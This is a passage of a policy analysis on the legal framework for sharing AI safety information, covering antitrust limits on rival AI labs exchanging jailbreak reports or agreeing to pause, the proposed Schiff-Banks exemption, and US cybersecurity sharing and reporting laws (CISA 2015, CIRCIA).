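In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticizes the government for leaving dozens of the bill's key issues to regulations that don't exist yet. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, when MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) described the hearings. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also wants changes to the Criminal Code, but Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by The Canadian Press, thinks existing offenses are sufficient when combined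 with the bill's new duties.

### Civil liberties objections

Critics expect companies to report too much. The Epoch Times, in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor Canadians' conversations more closely and pass more of them to the police. The bill's provision against compulsory searching only partly addresses this concern, because a company may still decide that searching is the safest way to show it acted responsibly. Department of Justice Canada's own review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists the right against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

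Because so few users plan attacks, even an accurate detector could flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be dangerous. The rest might be novelists, frightened teenagers or people with violent thoughts they would never act on, and a visit from armed police could do them serious harm. Some people would also stop confiding in a chatbot, including those it might have persuaded to seek help.

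Supporters of a duty can answer that companies already run such detectors and decide in private whom to report. A statute could require a trained person to review each case before a referral, restrict what the police receive and make companies publish how many referrals they make. It could also prohibit referrals below the threshold across the whole industry, which one company's policy can't do. These safeguards would reduce false alarms, but reviewers who wait for stronger evidence will miss more real attacks.

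Keeping more data for safety also gives the police more to search. In the Homeland Security case, investigators knew only a suspect's online nickname and two prompts he had described to an undercover agent, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. They obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the account. Pfefferkorn warns that the same technique could identify everyone who typed a given prompt. She recalls that location warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received before the company changed how it stored the data and could no longer comply.

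## Competition law and the sharing of safety information between rivals

Under competition law (antitrust law in the US), AI companies can warn rivals about a jailbreak with little legal risk, but sharing future prices or agreeing to delay a release can be illegal.

### How US courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main ways that courts apply it. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm.

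Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that even exchanging prices isn't automatically illegal, and that legality depends on factors such as the industry's structure and the nature of the information. In 1969 it had ruled against a group of cardboard box makers that told one another what they had last charged particular customers. The companies supplied about 90% of the boxes in their region, and a seller that knew its rival's price tended to match it.

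In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that shared salary data, a federal appeals court said that an exchange is more suspicious when the information is current, specific to particular companies or jobs, and not available to the public.

A newly discovered jailbreak is also current, specific and secret, but a competitor that receives it learns nothing about the sender's prices or customers that would make it compete less hard. The competitor can use the jailbreak to test its own model and repair the flaw.

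| What competitors share or agree | What a competitor could do with it | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Test and repair its own model | Low |
| An incident summary | Look for the same fault | Low, if it leaves out customers and product plans |
| A dangerous capability of an unreleased model | Prepare safeguards, but also guess what the rival will launch and when | Depends on the detail |
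| Recent usage by industry or region | See which markets a rival is winning | Higher, especially if the figures identify each company |
| Future prices or release dates | Raise prices or slow down without fear of losing customers | High |
| An agreement to delay a release | Stop competing for a time | Highest, and possibly illegal per se |

The usage figures needed to calculate incident rates are therefore riskier to exchange than information about jailbreaks. Combining several companies' figures would reduce the risk. Until 2023, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), offered a safe harbor for surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than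 25% of it.

Frontier developers would struggle to meet a test like that. In March a White House official counted "at least five frontier AI labs," according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A combined figure might therefore include barely enough companies, and it would fail the test if any one developer accounted for more than a quarter of all use.

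### Agreements to delay a release

Telling a competitor about a danger doesn't commit either company to do anything. The legal risk rises sharply if companies agree in advance that they will all stop work when one model fails a safety test.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies competition law to several versions of Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal that AI developers pause when a model fails a test. If each developer decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as a restriction on output and hold it illegal per se. In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which tells them all to pause when any model fails. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still hold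 back another company's product. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question, since a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

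The engineers' case is less of an obstacle to exchanging jailbreaks. It limits how a company can justify suppressing competition, and sharing a technical flaw suppresses very little competition.

### What the antitrust agencies have said

The agencies faced a similar problem with cybersecurity in 2014, when they found that some companies were reluctant to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In a joint policy statement that April, they said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same is true of most jailbreaks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the statement didn't settle the matter, and that Congress added an antitrust exemption for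 cyber threat information in 2015.

The agencies gave more general advice in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies presumed lawful, such as those whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the document relied on outdated policies and didn't reflect how the law had developed. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

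Felstead concedes that the safety zones would probably have been too limited to help frontier developers, so AI companies probably lost little when the zones ended. But companies also lost the guidelines' explanation of how the agencies would analyze agreements outside the zones.

In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and RAND and several other research and policy groups asked them to address AI safety. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security found in August that they had issued no guidance on sharing information about AI risks. In mid-November antitrust experts in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still calling for such guidance, so the agencies had apparently not issued a replacement by then.

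Even favorable guidance would protect companies only partly, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust suits and don't have to follow the agencies' views. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion about a specific plan, but both often take months, which is too slow when people are already using a jailbreak.

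The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research more durable protection. It guarantees that a court will use the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. But the guarantee applies to research under a contract, so it suits a planned testing program better than an urgent call between engineers. It also excludes agreements to restrict output. Still, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

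### What Frontier Model Forum members share

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 mostly covers information near the low-risk end of the table. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) may share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to define that scope.

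The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of the information:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- planning responses to incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- conducting safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse
- finding and fixing vulnerabilities in the company's own systems

A member that receives a jailbreak could therefore add it to its tests or train its model to resist it, but presumably couldn't use it in a sales pitch about the weaknesses of a rival's model.

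The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Only members could take part at that stage, but the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

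The agreement doesn't include usage figures in its categories. It probably wouldn't cover a case in which a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions either, because the Forum designed it for large-scale risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

Members have been more cautious about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. US developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale in violation of their terms of service. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026 that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Built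 In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, however, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as sharing information on how to prevent it. Both accounts could be true if the companies compared signs of distillation without planning a joint response.

Just Security cites a think tank's list of data that would help, including account details, network origins and patterns of behavior, all of which describe a company's customers. If developers shared such data and then agreed to refuse service to the same customers, someone they excluded could accuse them of a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn per se. A developer that receives a warning and decides on its own to close an account takes much less risk.

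Most of these accounts come from people who want clearer or more permissive rules. Meserole leads an organization that the developers support. He told the subcommittee that he was not advocating particular policies, but *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law. Two lawyers wrote the Just Security article after drafting an exemption themselves, and they acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation.

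Their evidence shows that company lawyers are cautious, not that the law prohibits the exchange. Felstead, who also favors new protections, thinks most safety collaboration would probably survive a lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption. Still, a lawyer's advice can stop an exchange that a court would have allowed, and companies rarely publish that advice.

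### The proposed exemption

In July 2026 Senators Schiff and Banks, in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, proposed to exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law. Adam Schiff is a Democrat and Jim Banks a Republican. Their bill is S. 5105, and its counterpart in the House of Representatives is H.R. 9914. It covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
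- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes
- unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

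Companies could exchange information or assistance related to these risks if they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with them. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the activity may serve another purpose. A company that receives information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it. The exemption for exchanging information would not cover fixing prices, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotting or sharing information about prices or costs.

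A warning about a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a nerve agent would clearly qualify. A report that a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice probably wouldn't, because none of the six categories covers ordinary harm to individual users. Monthly figures on usage by industry wouldn't qualify either unless the companies needed them to deal with one of the listed risks. The bill would therefore help with rare and extreme dangers much more than with routine monitoring.

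Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce the listed risks. They would first have to send the Justice Department's antitrust chief a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The bill doesn't require them to wait for an answer, and it doesn't limit how long a delay may last. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might not know what the companies had told the government.

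This second exemption could matter for distillation. Sharing signs of a suspicious account would fit the exemption for information, but an agreement to ban the account everywhere might count as a boycott. In that case, the companies would have to give notice beforehand and argue that they were limiting the "use" of AI.

The exemption would be an affirmative defense, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. This discourages companies from using safety as a cover for collusion, but an honest company might still have to hand over internal messages and defend its motives in court. A lawyer would be more comfortable approving the sharing of a jailbreak than a joint delay that also protected the companies' profits.

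The attorney general could ask a court to stop the conduct if the companies failed to prove their defense. The court could also stop it if the government showed that the cooperation was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith. For example, a joint delay might keep a security tool from the people defending hospitals and power stations.

Unlike agency guidance, the exemption would apply in private lawsuits and would cover state antitrust law to the extent it is consistent with federal law. It would leave privacy law and the companies' own contracts in force.

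### Objections to a safe harbor

The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that favors strong enforcement, opposes safe harbors. Most of the experts that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted anonymously in November opposed an exemption, although many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can more easily amend or withdraw guidance. A third said that if companies can't be trusted to make AI safe, it would be better to regulate them directly.

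These experts were asked about slowing or coordinating releases, so their answers are weaker evidence against a narrow exemption for sharing information about jailbreaks. Congress could pass the bill's exemption for sharing information without the one for delays.

The Trump administration has been skeptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies want a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat" implies that the exemption would protect them from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. But the enforcers have not ruled out cooperation. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition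 Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official says that they need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these are a problem.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defense policy bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The exemption was evidently not yet law by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were still debating whether Congress should create one at all.

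### What a duty would add

The Schiff and Banks bill would allow developers to share safety information with rivals but would not require it, so a developer could still withhold what it knows about a jailbreak.

A legal duty can also remove the need for companies to agree with one another. Just Security gives the example of a presidential order that asks developers to give the government 30 days to review a new model before release. Several companies might accept a longer review if their competitors did the same, but agreeing on it could break antitrust law. If a statute required 90 days from everyone, no company would need to consult its rivals. Felstead similarly argues that the antitrust problem would "largely fall away" if a statute required developers to stop work at a certain threshold.

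European law has an explicit defense for companies that the state compels to act anticompetitively. It comes from *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), a case about the French companies that held a legal monopoly on off-course betting on horse races. The Court of Justice held that the EU's competition rules apply only to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies do not break those rules if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves no possibility of competing, but the rules still apply if the law leaves them room to compete.

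This defense is narrow. In 2010 the Court rejected Deutsche Telekom's argument that the German regulator had approved its charges, because the company could still have adjusted its prices. A law that required AI developers to "cooperate on safety" would probably leave them too much choice to rely on *Ladbroke*. They would have a much better defense if the law required them to send each other specified details of a jailbreak within three days, but it would cover only sending those details, not discussing release dates on the same call.

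A national duty may stop protecting companies. In a 2003 case about Italian match manufacturers, the Court held that a competition authority must set aside a national law that requires companies to violate EU competition rules. The authority can't punish the companies for earlier conduct that the law required, but they can't use the law as a defense for conduct after the authority's decision becomes final.

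In the United States, the safest approach is for Congress to write an antitrust exemption into the statute that creates the duty. Without one, a company can argue that the newer law implicitly displaces antitrust law, but courts rarely accept this. The Supreme Court accepted the argument in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), where investors accused banks of colluding over the sale of new shares. It found antitrust law "clearly incompatible" with securities regulation in that setting, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise the conduct and was using it, and because there was a serious risk that antitrust courts would impose conflicting standards.

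An AI statute that required companies to exchange safety information but did not assign a regulator to supervise the exchange would be a poor match for that precedent. A court might also find that the companies could obey both the statute and competition law, for example by removing customer names and product plans from what they sent. They would then have no immunity for sending those details.

A duty under state law is subject to a different test. The Supreme Court exempts state-authorized conduct by private companies from federal antitrust law only if the state clearly expresses its policy and actively supervises the companies. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), California required wine producers to set resale prices and enforced the prices they chose. The Court found no immunity because the state didn't review whether the prices were reasonable.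 If California ordered AI developers to exchange usage figures but left the details to them, the exchange might lack immunity for the same reason.

Reporting to a government body avoids most of these antitrust problems. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a developer that files a required report by itself hasn't made an agreement with a competitor. The government body can remove customer names, combine usage figures and warn other developers about a flaw. Medical device manufacturers can already learn about faults in their rivals' devices from the reports that the FDA publishes.

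However, the government has to be a real intermediary. Sending information through a trade association doesn't give the same protection, because a court can find that competitors used the association to exchange it. Developers would also risk liability if they met beforehand to agree on what to leave out of their reports, since no law requires that agreement.

Reporting a flaw to an authority is slower than warning other developers directly, because the authority has to read the report, decide who needs it and pass it on. A jailbreak can spread within hours. The authority may also withhold details to protect trade secrets or an investigation. A reporting duty could supply regular incident and usage figures, but developers would still benefit from clear permission to alert one another directly about urgent flaws.

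## Cybersecurity: protected voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting

US cybersecurity law allows companies to share information about threats and requires some of them to report attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but sharing is voluntary. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies that run essential services to report serious attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), handles the information for the government under both laws.

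The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is the strongest counterexample to the claim that only legal duties open access to data. Congress has let it lapse twice, leaving companies without its protections each time.

### What CISA 2015 permits

Suppose a bank finds that attackers are e-mailing malware to its staff. It could warn other banks by sharing the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the malware and the address of the server the malware contacts. CISA 2015 calls such information *cyber threat indicators*. The Act also covers *defensive measures*, such as a filter that blocks the e-mails.

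The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* lets a company share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with any other company or with the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law." The company must have a cybersecurity purpose, but its lawyer doesn't have to check whether older statutes prohibit the sharing. The wording looks broad enough to override even the Stored Communications Act's ban on voluntarily disclosing message contents to the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also overrides state laws that restrict the sharing.

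Before sharing an indicator under this permission, the bank must remove any information that it knows to be about a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by using software. The bank would normally have to remove the name of the employee who opened the e-mail, but it could keep the attacker's address. Because the duty covers only what the bank knows at the time, overlooking a name doesn't make the sharing unlawful.

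Privacy was one of the main concerns when Congress debated the bill. Recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). In the DHS review, though, that finding rests largely on statements by the agency's own officials.

Under the antitrust exemption, competitors can exchange indicators and defensive measures and help one another deal with a threat. They still can't fix prices, divide markets, organize boycotts or swap customer lists and business plans. S. 5105, the Senate bill on AI safety information, follows this model.

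Under the liability shield, courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over sharing that complied with the Act. For the shield to cover a warning to the government, the bank generally has to use the DHS channel, so an e-mail straight to the FBI might not qualify. The Act also creates no duty to act on a warning. If it did, a company that received thousands of indicators might worry about being sued for ignoring one.

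The U.S. statute *6 USC 1504* protects information that a company, such as a bank, shares with the government. Journalists and competitors can't obtain it through public records requests, and the company keeps its trade secrets and legal privileges. Agencies may use the information only for purposes listed in the statute, mainly cybersecurity, specific threats of serious harm and certain crimes. They can't use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, although they may draw on it when writing new cybersecurity rules.

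These provisions address all four of the usual barriers, but only for technical information about cyber threats. CISA 2015 also doesn't release the bank from a contract to keep a customer's data confidential. The government can't demand indicators, or withhold its own warnings and contracts from a company that supplies none, so a company can receive everyone else's warnings without sharing anything itself.

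### Ten million indicators from very few sources

CISA 2015 also required DHS to build a system for receiving indicators. The system, Automated Indicator Sharing, began in 2016 and passes indicators between participants' computers in real time for free. The DHS inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives yearly figures up to the last full year before the Act first expired.

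| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 |

Although CISA 2015 was in force throughout this period, the volume of shared indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022 and then grew almost tenfold in a single year. Two participants account for most of the change. According to The Record, a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped in 2022, citing unspecified security concerns. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied about 86% of that year's total (89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one).

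The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many companies shared because of the permission. In 2021 most of the indicators seem to have come from the government, which didn't need protection from lawsuits. The 2024 total also appears to count many indicators twice, since the platform added more than 4 million to each collection.

The number of participants is more informative, and it fell 65% from its 2020 peak. The inspector general blamed the agency's poor outreach. When the inspectors asked 135 participants for their views, only 10 replied. All 10 were private, and those the inspectors interviewed called the system useful, but satisfied participants were probably more likely to reply.

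Sharing more indicators doesn't necessarily improve protection. An earlier inspector general's review of 2019 and 2020, when the volume was rising, found that the information was not always good enough to identify and counter threats (Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024)). The agency responded to concerns about quality by adding a score to each indicator, which recipients can use to filter out likely false alarms. Participants have told the agency that they can handle the volume but struggle to find the indicators relevant to their industry.

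The Act also protects sharing that isn't automated. Companies exchange warnings through industry groups called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through private alliances and by phone, and the inspector general's figures don't include those exchanges.

The law firm Wiley, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. But the FBI official it quotes did not mention the Act, and praised phone companies for inviting in the bureau's technicians, which they might have done without the Act.

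### The lapses of 2025 and 2026

CISA 2015 expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. The bill that ended the shutdown on November 12 extended the Act to January 30, 2026 (MoFo, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). The Act then lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a spending law on February 3 that extended it to September 30, 2026, retroactive to the first expiry. At the start of September, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported a further extension to December 11.

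By late November, Congress had still not agreed on a longer extension of the cyber information-sharing law, which as of November 23 was due to expire on December 11 (Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026)). A coalition of 35 industry groups was asking for renewal (DiMolfetta's *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026)), and business groups wanted a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill (Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026)).

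Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes how Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is blocking the law's renewal. He wants the renewal to bar the government from pressuring social media companies over what their users post, a demand that has little to do with sharing threat information. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials.

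The first lapse of the permission looks like a natural experiment. If the permission had been increasing data sharing, sharing should have fallen when it lapsed. Two people close to the subject gave very different accounts of what happened.

In November 2025 Michael Centrella, head of public policy at the cybersecurity company SecurityScorecard, wrote in CyberScoop that the number of indicators passing through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%. His article, *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, attributes the figure to "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners but gives no dataset, baseline or period. He also reported that several industry centers were sending alerts one or two days late, and that healthcare networks had detected 12% more ransomware since early October. He was arguing for renewal, so he had a reason to stress the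 damage.

Eleven months later, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act, and his remark is more credible because it weakens his case. But the Alliance's member companies had already chosen to exchange threat intelligence and were among the companies least likely to stop. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organizations from starting or expanding their sharing, a loss that wouldn't show up among established members.

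Both accounts could be true, because they cover different periods. Centrella described the first weeks without the Act, while Daniel was looking back over a year in which the Act had been in force for all but about seven weeks.

Even if Centrella's figure is right, the loss of legal protection may not explain it. The shutdown and the lapse began almost together, so fewer federal employees may have been available to handle indicators. The lapse did not legally require the government to switch off automated sharing. CRS points out that DHS had been developing the system under other legal powers before 2015, and the agency told the inspector general that it had no near-term plans to end the system.

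If the platform that supplied about 86% of the 2024 indicators had paused, the automated total would have fallen by well over 70% even if every other participant had shared as much as before. Neither Centrella nor Daniel gave company-by-company figures that could rule out this possibility.

Companies also had some reason to expect that Congress would make the protections retroactive. Peters introduced a bill to do so during the shutdown, and the February law eventually did. A lawyer who expected this could have advised clients to keep sharing. The lapse is therefore evidence of how companies behave when protection is uncertain, rather than when it has ended permanently.

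During the lapse, the law firm MoFo advised companies that they could still share information but at greater legal risk, and suggested that they record their reasons and involve their lawyers. This advice is unsurprising because the information is mostly technical, and few laws forbid, for example, a bank to reveal a malware fingerprint. The Act's main contribution may therefore be to save time and reassure lawyers. The Act's permission to share would matter more for the contents of messages, because older law prohibits some of those disclosures.

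The lapses are weak evidence for or against the claim. The better evidence against it is that companies shared useful information for a decade without a duty to do so.

### What CIRCIA requires

A little over six years after it permitted voluntary sharing, Congress added a duty to report. Attackers had compromised widely used software made by SolarWinds, and ransomware had shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) cites both attacks as reasons for abandoning a purely voluntary system. Shared indicators help other companies recognize an attack, but the government can't use them to work out how many companies attackers have broken into or how much those companies have paid in ransom.

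Suppose ransomware shuts down a power company's control systems. If CIRCIA covers the company, it must report the attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred. The agency can't shorten that limit. The company must also report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, preserve relevant data, and send updates until it has resolved the incident.

The U.S. Code lists the information a report must contain, where applicable and available. The power company would describe the affected systems, the dates, the effect on its operations, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defenses it had in place. A report of a ransom payment includes the amount and the payment instructions, which might help investigators trace the money.

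A covered incident involves actual harm or intrusion, such as a substantial loss of data, a disruption of operations or unauthorized access through a cloud provider. The bank that blocked the malicious e-mails would not have to report the attempt under CIRCIA, but it could share valuable indicators under CISA 2015. It could also report the near miss voluntarily under CIRCIA, which would give that report the same protections as a required one.

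### Subpoenas and protections

If the agency suspects that the power company has failed to report an attack, it first asks for information. After 72 hours without an adequate answer, it can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the attorney general can take the company to court, and a judge can punish continued refusal as contempt. The provisions on noncompliance set no fine for missing the reporting deadline.

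CIRCIA gives companies another reason to report promptly. A government body generally can't take regulatory action against a company using information obtained solely from that company's report. The same protection covers an answer to the agency's first request. But if the agency has to issue a subpoena, it can pass the resulting information to regulators or prosecutors, who may use it against the company.

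Required reports are also exempt from public records requests, and litigants can't use them as evidence. A plaintiff can still seek the company's ordinary records of the attack, because the protection covers only the report and documents created solely to prepare it. When the agency shares what it has learned with other infrastructure companies or the public, it must conceal the victim's identity.

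CIRCIA's reporting duty opens less access to private communications than CISA 2015's permission to share. According to the U.S. Code, nothing in CIRCIA permits or requires a communications provider to disclose what the Stored Communications Act protects. An e-mail company that suffered an attack would have to report it, but would need a separate exception to include its customers' messages. CISA 2015 has no such provision, so it may allow companies to share a malicious message that CIRCIA leaves out.

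An AI incident law that copied CIRCIA would have the same gap. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a developer could be required to report that its model had helped a user attack a hospital's network, yet still need an exception to that Act to include the conversation in the report.

### A duty still waiting for its rule

CIRCIA became law in March 2022, but its reporting duties take effect only on dates set by a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. A shutdown at DHS added to the delay.

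*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final CIRCIA rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10. At that point, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the law had apparently not produced any mandatory reports from private companies.

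Many companies told the agency that the proposed rule covered too many organizations and asked it to align the rule with other federal requirements. *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) describes similar complaints that three critical infrastructure sectors made to Congress's audit office. CIRCIA partly addresses the duplication. A company that already sends substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time doesn't have to report twice, but only if the two agencies have an agreement to share reports.

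The text of the final rule was not public in early October, so companies could not tell how far the agency had narrowed it. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the White House has often cleared such rules within a few weeks.

Meanwhile, the agency has been improving its voluntary form. A version announced on November 9 asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, deception or an insider. It also uses a standard vocabulary for describing attackers' methods, which should make the same campaign easier to recognize in reports from different victims. CIRCIA's reports will need similar consistency to be comparable.

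### What the permission and the duty yield

CRS describes sharing under CISA 2015 as continual and multidirectional, and reporting under CIRCIA as occasional and one-way. The table applies this comparison to the data each law can produce.

| | CISA 2015 | CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | Technical signs of an attack, including one that failed | An account of a serious attack and its effects |
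| First recipient | Any company or the government | The government |
| Speed | Seconds, if automated | Up to 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| Who can stay silent | Everyone | Companies and incidents outside the rule |
| Main gap | Companies that choose not to share | Near misses, and attacks that a company misses or hides |
| Can it support a rate? | No, because nobody knows what participants leave out | Partly, if companies comply and the agency knows how many the rule covers |

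Permission to share works well for urgent warnings that do the sender little harm. A bank loses nothing when a rival blocks the same malware, and it may get a useful warning in return. Explaining how attackers got past its defenses is much more embarrassing, and the bank gains less from it. Legal protection makes disclosure less risky but doesn't give the bank a reason to disclose, so a duty to report adds most for this second kind of information.

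Under CIRCIA, mandatory reports also lead to warnings like those shared voluntarily. The agency must review each report immediately and, if the threat is continuing, send anonymized indicators to others who need them. It must also use the data to support academic research where practicable. People outside companies and government would therefore benefit too, though researchers get no right to the reports themselves.

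The monthly briefings CIRCIA requires may provide better evidence on the two approaches. The agency will have to tell congressional leaders how many required reports and how many voluntary reports it received. If voluntary reports stay rare while required ones arrive in the thousands, the case for a duty will be stronger than any the 2025 lapse could support. A small number of required reports would be harder to interpret, since it could mean few attacks, a narrow rule or poor compliance.

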